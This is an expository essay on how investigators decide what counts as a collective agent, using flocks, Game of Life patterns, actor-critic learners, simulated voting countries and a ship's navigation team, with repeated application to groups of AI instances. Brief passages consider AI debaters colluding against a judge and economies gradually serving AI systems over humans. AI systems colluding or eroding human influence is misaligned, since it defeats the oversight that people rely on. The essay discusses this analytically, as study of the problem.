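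A flock of birds is a better candidate. Three rules are enough to simulate one: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' speed and direction, and stay close to the others. Stapleton and Froese accept that a flock may form itself and move itself, but they doubt that it has needs it can act on. The flock exists only while the birds follow the rules, so it can't change how it works when it is in danger. Ant colonies are better candidates still. They raise their own new members and use chemical markers to keep strangers out, and the ants adjust their behaviour to keep the colony's food supply and temperature within safe limits.

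According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that gliders satisfy Maturana and Varela's conditions, and so do blocks, which are squares of four cells that stay on. The rule about boundaries is less demanding than it sounds, since a block maintains its boundary just by not changing. Self-production could pick out candidate units, but someone would still have to test whether they do anything for a purpose.

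A group of AI instances that started new instances, replaced failed ones and controlled access to its message store would come closer to passing the test than most current groups. But a group can do harm without maintaining itself, so an investigator who examined only self-maintaining groups could miss a dangerous one.

### Two copies with the same prompt

Suppose an operator tosses a coin and then sends two instances of one model the same question, whose right answer is yes for heads and no for tails. The instances always answer correctly and never communicate. Their answers always match, so their complete local integration is 1 bit, the same as for the two coins. A common cause has made the instances look like a unit, as it may have done for the three models that made nearly identical errors about the stock market.

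An investigator who knows about the question can correct for it. Once the calculation treats the question as known, each answer has probability 1, and the score falls to log₂(1 ÷ (1 × 1)) = 0. Real instances answer with some randomness, but if their random choices are independent, their answers are also independent given the model and the prompt.

This correction can also hide a real connection. Suppose the first instance chooses yes or no at random and writes its choice in a shared message store, and the second reads the message and copies it. Here the first instance does influence the second, but if the investigator treats the contents of the store as known, the score is again 0. To get the right result, the investigator must already have decided whether the store is part of the suspected unit or part of the background, and the calculation was supposed to help with that decision.

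Doubrovinski proves that watching is sometimes not enough, whatever measure the observer uses. In a simplified version of the proof, each cell in a row has a red light and a blue light. Two stretches of the row show the same pattern of red lights, and all the blue lights are off. Under one law, nothing ever changes. Under another, the red lights stay the same, but any lit blue light moves one cell to the right at each step. With no blue lights on, the row looks the same forever under both laws. But if someone switches on blue lights in the left-hand stretch, those lights will reach the right-hand stretch under the second law and stay where they are under the first.

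The remedy is to intervene by changing the first AI instance's answer and rerunning the second instance with the same prompt. The second answer changes if that instance reads the first one's message, but stays the same if the two share only a question. This is much easier with software than with ants, provided the investigator still has the original model, prompts and tools.

An investigator has to measure how much information about a change gets through, as well as whether any does. Doubrovinski describes two worlds that look the same and in which the same interventions have effects in the same places. In one, a moving pattern carries the whole change forward, while in the other each cell passes on only a single bit of it. Similarly, one AI instance might act on every detail of another's plan, or only notice that a message has arrived.

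Intervening can also show that identical copies are separate individuals. Under the *parity rule*, a cell turns on if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours were on. Any pattern in a *q*-by-*q* square splits into four parts that move off in different directions. From step *q* on, a change to one part doesn't reach the places where the others will be, so Doubrovinski counts four individuals, even when all four are exact copies of the original. By the same reasoning, having the same weights and prompt doesn't make two AI instances one unit.

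Copies also make it easy to construct gerrymandered units. Half of the copy heading east and the complementary half of the copy heading west together have as many cells as the original and contain everything needed to reconstruct it. Doubrovinski has to exclude such "chimeras" by separately requiring that a unit's cells form a connected region. For AI systems, an equivalent requirement might be that a unit's members can affect one another directly. This would rule out a unit made of two instances that have no contact, but it would do little to narrow down a group in which everyone can write to the same message store.

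### The cost of checking

Biehl's measure has to consider every way of splitting a pattern. A pattern with three components can be split in 4 ways, one with ten in 115,974 ways, and one with twenty in about 52 trillion. For the 22 cells of a glider at a single moment, the number is about 4.5 quadrillion. These counts are for one candidate unit, and a system of twenty components contains more than a million candidates. Biehl writes that the method is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

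Other methods run into similar limits. Krakauer and colleagues' measures need the probability of each pair of present and next states, and twenty on-off components have about 1.1 trillion such pairs. Juel and colleagues limited their creatures to eight elements, which made a complete causal analysis possible. Even for the glider, Beer found more than 40 billion arrangements of 49 cells that lead to a glider one step later, and had to estimate later steps by random sampling.

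An AI instance is much harder to describe than a cell because it can write an enormous number of different texts. In practice, an investigator has to reduce each instance to a few variables, such as which file it changed or whether it agreed to a request, and this may hide a link between two instances. Riedl's number-guessing experiments, which applied information measures to groups of language-model instances, avoided much of this difficulty because each instance's output was a single number. But Riedl had chosen the groups beforehand and did not have to find them.

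## A learning system made of an actor and a critic

Investigators can avoid some of these difficulties by studying a program small enough to take apart. One example is the *actor-critic* learner, a common two-part design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each available action will earn, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor succeeds if the prediction for its chosen action is high, and the critic succeeds if that prediction is close to the reward that follows. Neither component is judged by how much reward the program earns, yet the program as a whole seems to aim at earning a lot of it.

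### Swapping the payments

Suppose action *a* gives a reward of 1 and action *b* gives a reward of 3. Once the critic has learned this, the actor picks *b* every time. Then someone swaps the rewards. In the table below, after each action, the critic moves its prediction for that action halfway towards the reward received. The actor usually picks the action with the higher prediction but occasionally tries the other, as in round 4.

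| Round after the swap | Action | Payment | Prediction for *a* | Prediction for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | | | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | *b* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | *b* | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | *b* | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | *a* (a trial) | 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | *a* | 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

From round 5 on, the actor picks *a* because the prediction for *a* is now higher. If the actor had never tried *a*, the prediction for *b* would have fallen towards 1 without going below it, and the actor would have kept picking *b*. The critic's success depends only on its prediction for the chosen action, so a wrong prediction about the other action does not reduce that success.

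Now suppose someone freezes the critic before the swap. Its predictions stay at 1 and 3, so the actor picks *b* forever, earning 1 per round when it could earn 3.

The goal an investigator attributes to the system depends on where they draw the boundary. If only the actor is inside, and the critic's predictions stay fixed, the unit doesn't respond to rewards and seems to pursue high predictions. If only the critic is inside, the unit seems to pursue accuracy. If both are inside and the critic is still learning, the unit's choices follow the rewards, so it seems to pursue reward. If the critic is frozen, the pair doesn't respond to rewards.

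Adding an engineer who retrains the critic whenever earnings fall would make the unit responsive again. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning the way they treat the thermostat and its designers, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy.

### Finding agents by changing consequences

Kenton and colleagues turn experiments like the swap into a general procedure. A modeller lists the variables that describe one round, such as the action and the reward. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that sets its value. The payment table is the mechanism for the reward, and the actor's policy is the mechanism for the action. The experimenter changes one mechanism, leaves a second free to adapt, and holds the rest fixed. After giving the system time to learn, the experimenter checks whether the second mechanism has changed in response.

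A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in the consequences, and stops responding once the experimenter cuts the variable off from everything it affects. The procedure also separates goals from means. In one example, a mouse can go left or right on ice that makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would learn to go left. But if the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice. The procedure therefore labels the cheese as the goal and the position as a means.

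In an actor-critic learner, the procedure finds two agents. When the experimenter changes how actions lead to rewards, the critic changes its predictions, but the actor behaves the same as long as the experimenter holds those predictions fixed.

This helps with a puzzle that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. In one reasonable-looking diagram of the program, only the critic is an agent. The usual rules for reading such diagrams then imply that the program has no incentive to influence the reward, or the state of the world that produces it, which Kenton and colleagues think is clearly wrong. Their two-agent diagram avoids this mistake, but it doesn't give the right answer either, because the usual rules cover only single agents. They also draw a coarser diagram with one agent whose goal is the reward. They call this diagram accurate too, but don't explain what justifies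 replacing two agents with one.

The choice of variables can change which things count as decisions and goals. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If a modeller includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer a decision, while leaving out only the readings makes it the goal. All three descriptions are reasonable, because somebody designed the thermometer to give correct readings.

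The procedure can also draw the wrong boundary between agents. It assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same goal, so it treats a human and a robot with a shared goal as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. The procedure can also miss an agent whose actions benefit it only through another agent's reaction, such as someone who does favours to receive them in return. Both problems could easily arise in a group of AI instances working for an operator.

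MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure finds an agent when a model includes the mechanisms as separate variables, but not when essentially the same model leaves them out. Their own score doesn't require these variables.

### Replacing two agents with one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give the missing argument for the coarser diagram in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a group a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent correctly predicts its behaviour. Its members don't need to share intentions or know about the group.

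The argument begins with a *rationality relation*, a rule that specifies which policies are rational for a given goal in given circumstances. The main one is *best response*. A policy *s* is a best response to circumstances *c*, which include everyone else's policies, if no other available policy has a higher expected utility in *c*. If the goal is reward, *b* is the only best response while it gives a reward of 3 and *a* gives 1. After the swap, *a* is the only best response. If both gave 2, both would be best responses.

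A component is an agent, relative to a goal and a rationality relation, if its actual policy is on the list in all circumstances. A constant goal, which values every outcome equally, would make every component an agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues define a *non-trivial agent* as one that also has different policies in at least two sets of circumstances. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify because it follows the same policy throughout, even though it switches the heater on and off. A faulty critic that outputs nonsense whenever the payments change would still qualify, since its policy changes and the constant goal allows any policy. An investigator therefore also has to check whether knowing the goal helps predict what the component does.

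The last ingredient is *causal abstraction*. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if it gives the right answers about what happens when someone changes the detailed system. To check this, a modeller has to say which detailed variables correspond to each simple variable, how to translate their values, and how to translate changes to their mechanisms. Call the translation of values τ and the translation of changes ω. For every change *y* that ω covers, the following two procedures must give the same probabilities:

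- Make the change *y* in the detailed model, then translate the outcome with τ.
- Translate the change into ω(*y*), then make it in the simple model.

The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change in the simple model is the translation of some change in the detailed one.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to an actor-critic learner whose action leads to one of two states. Suppose action *a* leads to state 1 with probability *s*ₐ and otherwise to state 0, and the two states yield a reward with probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₀. The expected reward from *a* is then

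*s*ₐ*r*₁ + (1 − *s*ₐ)*r*₀

and the formula for *b* is the same with *s*_b in place of *s*ₐ. In the detailed model, the critic's predictions equal these two amounts, and the actor picks the action with the higher prediction. The simple model has no critic, only an agent that picks the action with the higher expected reward. Both models produce the same action for every setting of the probabilities. The simple model is therefore a strong abstraction, and its one agent maximises reward.

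The proof provides no translation for changes to the critic, so it doesn't cover freezing the critic. If someone froze the critic and swapped the payments, the simple model would predict *a*, but the real program would pick *b*. The equations also describe a program that has finished learning, so the simple model would be wrong in the first few rounds of the table.

The proof also doesn't settle whether the critic is inside the boundary. The agent's choice in the simple model corresponds to the actor's choice alone, and the model leaves out the critic, whereas in the same authors' voting simulation many citizens combine into one country. Someone could still treat the critic as part of the actor's surroundings. The freezing experiment gives a reason to include it, because the choices stop following the payments when the critic stops learning. Cutting the power would have the same effect, but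 the power supply delivers the same current whatever the payments are, while the critic's predictions change with them.

### When a shared goal isn't enough

Suppose two AI instances must each choose an old or a new file format. Each scores 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. But if both instances use the old one, neither can gain by switching alone, so staying with it is a best response for each. A one-agent model would wrongly rule out this outcome.

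Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these scores to show that two agents with the same goal may not form a collective agent. If each instance instead assumes that the other will respond in the best way, both choose the new format, and the one-agent model is a strong abstraction. Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges agents that share a goal, but in this game the agents also need to reason in a way that leads them to coordinate.

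### Ruling out a group agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some units can't be non-trivial agents. The result applies to any simple model that is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. A unit in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if it meets two conditions:

1. Each of the detailed components that make up the unit follows a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
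2. The simple model keeps every distinction in the information on which the unit acts.

The second condition is needed because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heater below 18 degrees, but the simple model calls any temperature below 20 "cool". In winter, most cool readings are below 18, so the heater is usually on when the room is cool. In spring, most cool readings are around 19, so the heater is usually off. In the simple model, the thermostat seems to change its policy with the season.

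The proposition might help show that a group is safe. For example, it might be applied to *debate*, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the systems colluded. But the condition about fixed rules is hard to meet, because even one component that is still learning breaks it.

The condition is also hard to apply to language models. An instance whose weights don't change follows a fixed rule for turning one text into another. Suppose it reads that the payments have been swapped and switches from *b* to *a*. If the model of the system includes that message as an input, the instance's rule hasn't changed, and by the proposition it is not a non-trivial agent. If the model of the system omits the message, the instance's policy seems to have changed, and the proposition doesn't apply. A group of such instances could be very good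 at pursuing reward and still not count as a non-trivial agent in a model that includes their messages.

### Moving the line between agent and environment

To show how moving the boundary can change which policy is best, Jiang constructs an example much like the following game. A program chooses one of two coins, someone tosses it, and the program calls heads or tails. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. A camera films the result before the program makes its call, but a filter blurs the picture so much that heads and tails look the same.

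If the filter is part of the environment, the best policy is to choose the biased coin and call heads, which is right 90% of the time. If the filter is part of the agent, the environment provides a clear picture, and the best policy is to look at the coin and call what it shows. This is right every time, so the choice of coin doesn't matter.

A program that chooses the biased coin and calls heads does equally well under both descriptions, but it is optimal only if the filter is outside. With the filter inside, it fails the best-response test unless the modeller limits the available policies to those that work with a blurred picture.

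Jiang concludes that recordings of a player who can see the coin may be useless for training the program by imitation, since that player has no reason to prefer the biased coin.

### Correct prediction as a boundary rule

Causal abstraction suggests accepting a boundary if a simpler model that treats everything inside it as one unit correctly predicts the effects of changing the system. The simpler model doesn't have to contain an agent, so investigators can apply this rule before asking about goals. The rule excludes, for example, a model of Miller's class as one student who wants a holiday, because the dean's promise would leave C's answers much the same.

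The rule can test a proposed grouping, but someone still has to choose the variables, group them and provide the translations. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), whether a neural network implements an algorithm is "always relative to a specific *alignment*" between the network's variables and the algorithm's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them is flexible enough. They also tested language models with random weights on the task of identifying which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something. They copied internal values from one run of a model into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With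 a flexible enough translation, the output changed as predicted 100% of the time, even though untrained models can't do the task. Allowing only linear translations prevents such empty matches, but some networks may store information in non-linear ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

These results concern single networks, but an investigator could make the same mistake with a group by using an elaborate translation to read a plan into unrelated messages. The actor-critic proof doesn't have this problem because its translations leave every action, state and probability unchanged.

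Investigators also have to say what counts as making a given change. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) describe a conversation in which Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar changes one of two quantities. She accepts that he has made the right change only when the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if people interpret changes in this circular way, no experiment can refute a model that fits the original data. Someone who believes that an actor-critic learner maximises reward could likewise dismiss every failure to switch by saying that the critic must have been frozen. They could prevent this by specifying the experiment in advance, for example by committing to change only the payment table, leave the critic running and wait 100 rounds.

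Even with these precautions, the rule can accept several boundaries. A modeller could put a desk lamp in the same unit as the actor and use a translation that ignores the lamp. The simple model would predict the program's choices just as well, so the rule would accept the larger unit, although Biehl's measure would reject it.

The one-agent and two-agent models of an actor-critic learner also both pass, and here neither contains anything irrelevant. They cover different changes. An engineer who only wants to predict how the program will respond to new rewards can use the one-agent model, but an engineer who plans to freeze the critic needs the two-agent model.

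## Five countries and a thousand citizens: collectives inside collectives

An actor-critic learner has only two parts, so anyone can check by hand whether one agent could represent both. Jørgensen and colleagues also tried their method on a much larger group, a simulated world of five countries and 1,000 citizens who vote on how much their country should pollute. They asked whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict what happens when the citizens' preferences change. If it can, it is at least roughly a causal abstraction of the detailed model, and there is a case for treating each country as a unit.

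The smallest country has 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution from the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total for all five. A citizen gains from some pollution at home, perhaps through cheaper energy, but the gain levels off, and pollution from anywhere does harm. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. To change people's preferences, the experimenters reduce *a* by a different amount for each person, as a tax or a campaign might. The countries then settle on new pollution levels.

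In the five-agent model, each country has a utility function of the same form but its own values of *A*, *B* and *D*, and picks the best pollution level given what the others do. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how a change in the citizens' preferences should alter the countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested the model on 500 new changes and compared it with a baseline that ignores the change and predicts the original pollution levels.

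| Voting rule | Error with one agent per country | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

These are average errors, added up over the five countries. For scale, if every citizen had middling preferences, total pollution would be about 8.3.

### Three voting rules

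Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the pollution level that gives them the highest total utility. Payments ensure that citizens gain nothing by lying. In the usual version, a citizen whose report changes the decision pays an amount equal to everyone else's total loss from the change.

A country that votes this way fits the one-agent model exactly, because its citizens' utilities add up to another utility of the same form, in which *A* is the sum of all the *a*s, and likewise for *B* and *D*. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from the neural network's imperfect learning, and is roughly the error to expect when the unit is a perfect fit.

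Under median voting, each citizen votes for a pollution level and the middle vote wins. If five citizens want levels of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, the country chooses 4. A tax that lowers the 4 to a 3 changes the result, but one that only lowers the 9 to an 8 doesn't. The country acts like its middle citizen, and the one-agent model works well as long as that citizen stays in the middle. But when other countries pollute more, citizens who care most about world pollution lower their votes the most, and someone else may end up in the middle, which an agent with fixed preferences can't reproduce exactly.

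The random dictator rule picks one citizen in each country, whose preferences alone decide the level. The five-agent model doesn't include this random draw. If half of a country's citizens want a level of 2 and the other half want 10, a forecast of 6 is always wrong by 4. The baseline here averages over many draws, so it has the same problem, and the five-agent model did slightly worse than the baseline.

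The countries still act like agents. Once the draw has picked a dictator, the country maximises a utility of the form the model assumes, and someone who knew all five dictators' preferences could predict the pollution levels perfectly. But no single agent lasts from one vote to the next. As with Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, whether a country counts as an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.

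### One person standing in for many

In economics, a *representative agent* is an imaginary person who stands in for a whole population. Jackson and Yariv (2018) prove in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that such an agent exists only if people's preferences have a very restricted form.

For example, suppose two people share a reward, and each has a constant level of risk aversion, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. If the pair maximises the average of their utilities, its risk aversion is 0.5 when the reward is 1, but only about 0.3 when the reward is 16. The pair becomes less risk-averse as the reward grows, although neither member does, so no single person with constant risk aversion would always make the same choices as the pair.

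The simulation avoids this difficulty because *a*, *b* and *d* each multiply a single term of the utility. The good result for VCG therefore depends as much on the formula for the citizens' utility as on the voting rule. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they prioritized simplicity over realism.

Even a representative that fits today may not fit after a policy changes. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) describes a stock market model in which a new rule restricts only some investors. A representative investor constructed before the rule gives misleading predictions of the rule's effects, because the rule changes whom the representative would have to represent. The simulation's tests partly guard against this because they include changes that affect citizens unequally.

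### Two countries or one bloc?

A smaller example with the same kind of utility shows how different boundaries can lead to different predictions. Suppose the first country has *A* = 12, the second has *A* = 8, and both have *B* = *D* = 1. A country acting alone does best at *q* = *A*/2 − *Q*, so the first country chooses 6 − *Q* and the second chooses 4 − *Q*. Adding these gives *Q* = 10 − 2*Q*, so total pollution is 3.33.

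Now suppose the two countries are a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities. This agent counts the harm to both countries, so the best levels are 6 − 2*Q* and 4 − 2*Q*. Adding these gives *Q* = 10 − 4*Q*, so total pollution is only 2. If a new tax reduces the first country's *A* to 9, the two models again give different results.

| First country's *A* | Total pollution, two agents | Total pollution, one agent |
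|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.83 | 1.7 |

Two self-interested countries could reach a total of 2 by signing a binding treaty, which would raise the first country's utility from 13.8 to 16 and the second's from −6.2 to −4. An investigator who measured only that total might mistake the two countries for one agent.

Changing *A* would reveal a treaty with fixed quotas, because pollution would stay at 2 instead of falling to 1.7. But if the countries renegotiated every year, they might well agree on 1.7. Suspending the treaty's penalties would reveal more. If the first country expected the second to keep to its quota, it would raise its own pollution from 2 to 3, whereas an agent that really cared about the sum would not. The investigator would still have to decide whether the penalties are part of the unit, a question that also arises for the critic in an actor-critic learner.

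A good fit can also mislead when there is no treaty at all. Consider an agent that controls both countries and maximises

12*q*₁ − *q*₁² + 8*q*₂ − *q*₂² − *Q*²

This agent counts the harm from world pollution once, instead of once for each country. Its best levels are 6 − *Q* and 4 − *Q*, the same as two separate countries would choose, and they still match if 12 becomes 9. The same construction works for any number of countries with this kind of utility, if the modeller first divides each country's own terms by its *D*. One agent controlling the whole world would therefore explain the simulation's VCG results as well as five agents do. To compare boundaries fairly, an investigator has to fix the candidate's goal beforehand, for example as the sum of the members' utilities, instead of choosing whichever goal fits best.

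### Groups that cross borders

Jørgensen and colleagues test only whole countries. They drew the boundaries where the simulation counts the votes, so their results don't show that the method could have found the countries without being given the borders.

To find out, an experimenter could try other groups. There are ten ways to pair up five countries, and the experimenter could model each pair as one agent that maximises the sum of its members' utilities. Groups of individual citizens are harder to test. Suppose that the steelworkers of all five countries are a candidate unit. They don't set any country's pollution level, so the experimenter first has to decide what counts as the group's action, such as the votes its members cast under median voting. The test could then go as follows:

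1. Choose the cross-border groups, their actions and their goals before running anything. Include some groups of randomly chosen citizens.
2. Change the preferences of some members of each group and let everyone vote again.
3. Check whether treating the group as one agent predicts the other members' votes better than treating them as separate voters who respond to world pollution.

Step 3 has to compare the two models because an average of unrelated votes can also be easy to predict. The right answer is known in the existing simulation, where citizens vote for themselves and have no contact across borders, so a sound test should reject the steelworkers as a collective. The experimenter could then add an alliance of steelworkers who agree to vote together and see whether the test detects it. A test that failed either check would be of little use on groups of AI instances whose membership nobody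 knows.

### Citizen, country and bloc

If the steelworkers did form an alliance, each would belong to both a country and the alliance. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition doesn't allow this within one model, because each detailed variable can belong to at most one variable in the simple model. An investigator could build one model with countries and another with alliances, and both might predict well. But neither would represent a conflict between a country and an alliance over the same citizen's vote.

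Memberships overlap like this in real climate politics. According to the Council of the EU's *Paris Agreement on climate change* (2025), every EU country has ratified the agreement, and the EU as a whole has a target of cutting emissions by at least 55% by 2030. The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026) reports that the EU and all 27 member states refused to endorse the final decision at the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. A diplomat from outside the EU might reasonably treat it as one party in the talks. Someone forecasting how its members will divide the emissions cuts would treat each country as an agent, and someone planning an election campaign would look at voters.

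The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls this pattern *hierarchical agency*. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he follows Dennett in asking whether it is useful to describe something in terms of beliefs and goals. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat. Agency is hierarchical when such descriptions are useful on at least two levels at once, as with a company and its departments. Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real "superagent" from agents that merely spend time together.

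In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says he wants a theory in which groups and their members are the same kind of object and can have goals about one another, which existing theories do not provide. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two countries. Voting theory describes how members produce a group decision, but a decision is not an agent, and the theory can't easily express what it means for a company to want its employees to be more loyal. Markets allow influence in both directions, but people in groups do much more than trade.

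Kulveit sets out these requirements without equations. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) present a formal theory that meets some of them. They represent an agent by the probability it assigns to each outcome, and treat a high probability as both a prediction and a preference. They combine agents into a group by taking a weighted geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The group is therefore the same kind of object as its members and can join a larger group.

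They prove that any such agent can be split into any number of different subagents that combine to give exactly the same probabilities. So when someone looking for boundaries finds a set of parts that would add up to the observed whole, that is no evidence that the whole has those parts.

### How many levels to count

The best argument for allowing several levels is that they help investigators answer different questions. A model of the bloc might predict how it will respond to a foreign tariff, and a model of its citizens might predict how they will respond to a petrol tax. Investigators also need both levels to describe a conflict between the bloc and its citizens, so they would miss that conflict if they applied integrated information theory's exclusion rule.

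Using several levels can lead to double counting. In the two-country example with a treaty, the countries' utilities are 16 and −4, which add up to 12. If someone counts the bloc as a third agent with a utility of 12, the total becomes 24, although nobody is better off. Similarly, an observer in Antalya could report that one, 27 or 28 agents refused to endorse the decision.

Having several levels can also make it unclear who is responsible. Citizens can blame their government for a polluting power station, the government can blame the bloc's rules, and the bloc can reply that its members voted for those rules. The same problem arises when AI instances pass work to one another. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists accountability, authority, budget and the ability to withdraw permission as things that might have to carry over when one agent delegates a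 goal to another, but it leaves the question open.

These are good reasons to choose one level before adding anything up, but they don't show that only one level is real. An investigator can use citizens, countries and blocs to make predictions and still count only citizens when calculating who gained or lost. Responsibility is harder to assign this way, because good predictions don't determine who should answer for what.

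### When a group acts against its members

A group can harm a member just by maximising total utility. Suppose the second country doesn't mind world pollution, so its *D* is 0. Acting alone, it would choose a level of 4 and have a utility of 16. A bloc that maximised total utility would cut that level to 0.67, and the country's utility would fall to 4.9. The first country would gain more than enough to compensate the second, but the bloc's goal doesn't require it to do so.

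More surprisingly, a group can seem to prefer what every member likes less. Kirman reports an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, with two consumers who each receive a fixed share of their combined income. At any prices, an imaginary representative consumer would buy exactly what the two buy together. Yet the representative prefers the first of two situations, while both consumers prefer the second. So even if a goal perfectly predicts a group's choices, achieving it might not be good for anyone in the group.

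Lee and colleagues study when joining a group benefits its members. In their theory, a member gains if the group shifts probability towards outcomes to which that member gives a high probability. Suppose two people choose between tea and coffee, and the first gives tea a probability of 80% and the second 60%. With equal weights, the group gives tea about 71%, so the first person loses and the second gains. Two people who disagree can never both gain when there are two outcomes, but they can when there are three. For example, if both give tea 90% but disagree about whether coffee or juice is second best, the group gives tea 90.8%, and both gain slightly.

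They also prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. A country might similarly benefit from joining a bloc while some of its citizens suffer, so an investigator who compared only how each country fared before and after joining would miss the harm.

Comparing goals doesn't always reveal a conflict either. Kulveit gives the example of a cult, whose members lose some of their agency to the group but approve of what they are doing. If an investigator asks them what they want, their answers will match the cult's goals. Asking what they wanted before they joined, or seeing what happens when someone tries to leave, might be more informative. Kulveit contrasts cults with well-functioning families, where belonging makes members more capable of pursuing their own goals.

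A group may also treat its members well only because it needs them. Kulveit argues that companies and states treat people fairly well partly because they rely on human brains, and that this could change as they rely more on AI instead. He compares this to countries that live off oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because their rulers depend less on the population. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that Norway is rich in oil and remains democratic. Kulveit replies that countries that had decent institutions before they became rich in resources may keep those institutions.

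*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how an economy could keep growing by the usual measures while more and more of its activity served AI systems instead of human needs. A company in such an economy might go on seeking profit as before. An investigator who drew the boundary around the whole company might find that its goal had not changed, even if the people inside no longer had any influence over it.

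## A ship's navigation team: when tools and records belong to the unit

The countries in the voting simulation consist only of citizens. A real organisation also has computers, forms and filing cabinets, and an investigator has to decide whether those belong to the unit too. The best-known study of this question began in 1984, when Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist at a US Navy research centre, started observing how sailors work out where their ship is. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the whole navigation team, rather than any one sailor, as the system that does the computing.

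In open water, one person usually navigates alone. When a ship enters or leaves port, the work can be too much for one person, so a team takes over. On the helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, the team had up to ten members. They fixed the ship's position about every three minutes, as Keller and Bazerman describe in *Review Symposium* (1996).

### One position fix

1. A member of the team gives the signal over a telephone circuit. Two bearing-takers, one on each side of the ship, aim telescopic sights at three landmarks chosen beforehand. Each sight has a scale, linked to the gyrocompass, that shows the landmark's direction in degrees.
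2. The bearing-takers report the numbers over the circuit to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets each number on a *hoey*, a kind of protractor, and uses it to draw a line on the chart through the landmark.
5. The ship is where the three lines cross.

Suppose a bearing-taker reads 045 for a lighthouse. According to Seifert and Hutchins's *Learning from Error*, this may be no more to the bearing-taker than three digits on a scale. The plotter has to work out that the lighthouse lies to the north-east, and so draws a line south-west from the lighthouse on the chart. The bearing-taker can't place the ship from one direction, and the plotter may never have looked at the lighthouse. The plotter comes closest to computing the position, but does it with numbers other people measured and a chart other people surveyed. Even the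 navigator, who supervises and understands all of the work, relies mainly on the chart and the log.

Two lines are enough to fix a position, so the third is a check. Small errors make the lines form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. If a bearing-taker misreads the direction of a landmark one nautical mile away by 10 degrees, the line moves by about 320 metres and the triangle becomes much larger. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they watched, but the teams caught and corrected almost all of them. An investigator would underestimate the team by testing each sailor separately, and would miss most of the mistakes by looking only at the finished fixes.

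Miller's class also outperformed most of its members, but they didn't correct one another. The navigation team could also change its methods. When a major mechanical failure made the usual procedure impossible, the sailors improvised a new one and soon turned it into a routine. These differences make the team a much better candidate unit than the class. But the sailors could not have fixed the ship's position without the chart, the log and the instruments, so the unit may not consist only of sailors.

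Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires Hutchins's description of the work but argues that it would be no weaker without the talk of cognition. This is helpful when testing for goals, because an investigator only has to decide whether a chart belongs to the system being tested, not whether it can think. But philosophers have mostly argued about thinking, so their rules need some adapting.

### A notebook that counts as memory

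Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. They cite research on Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn shapes on the screen just to find out whether they fit.

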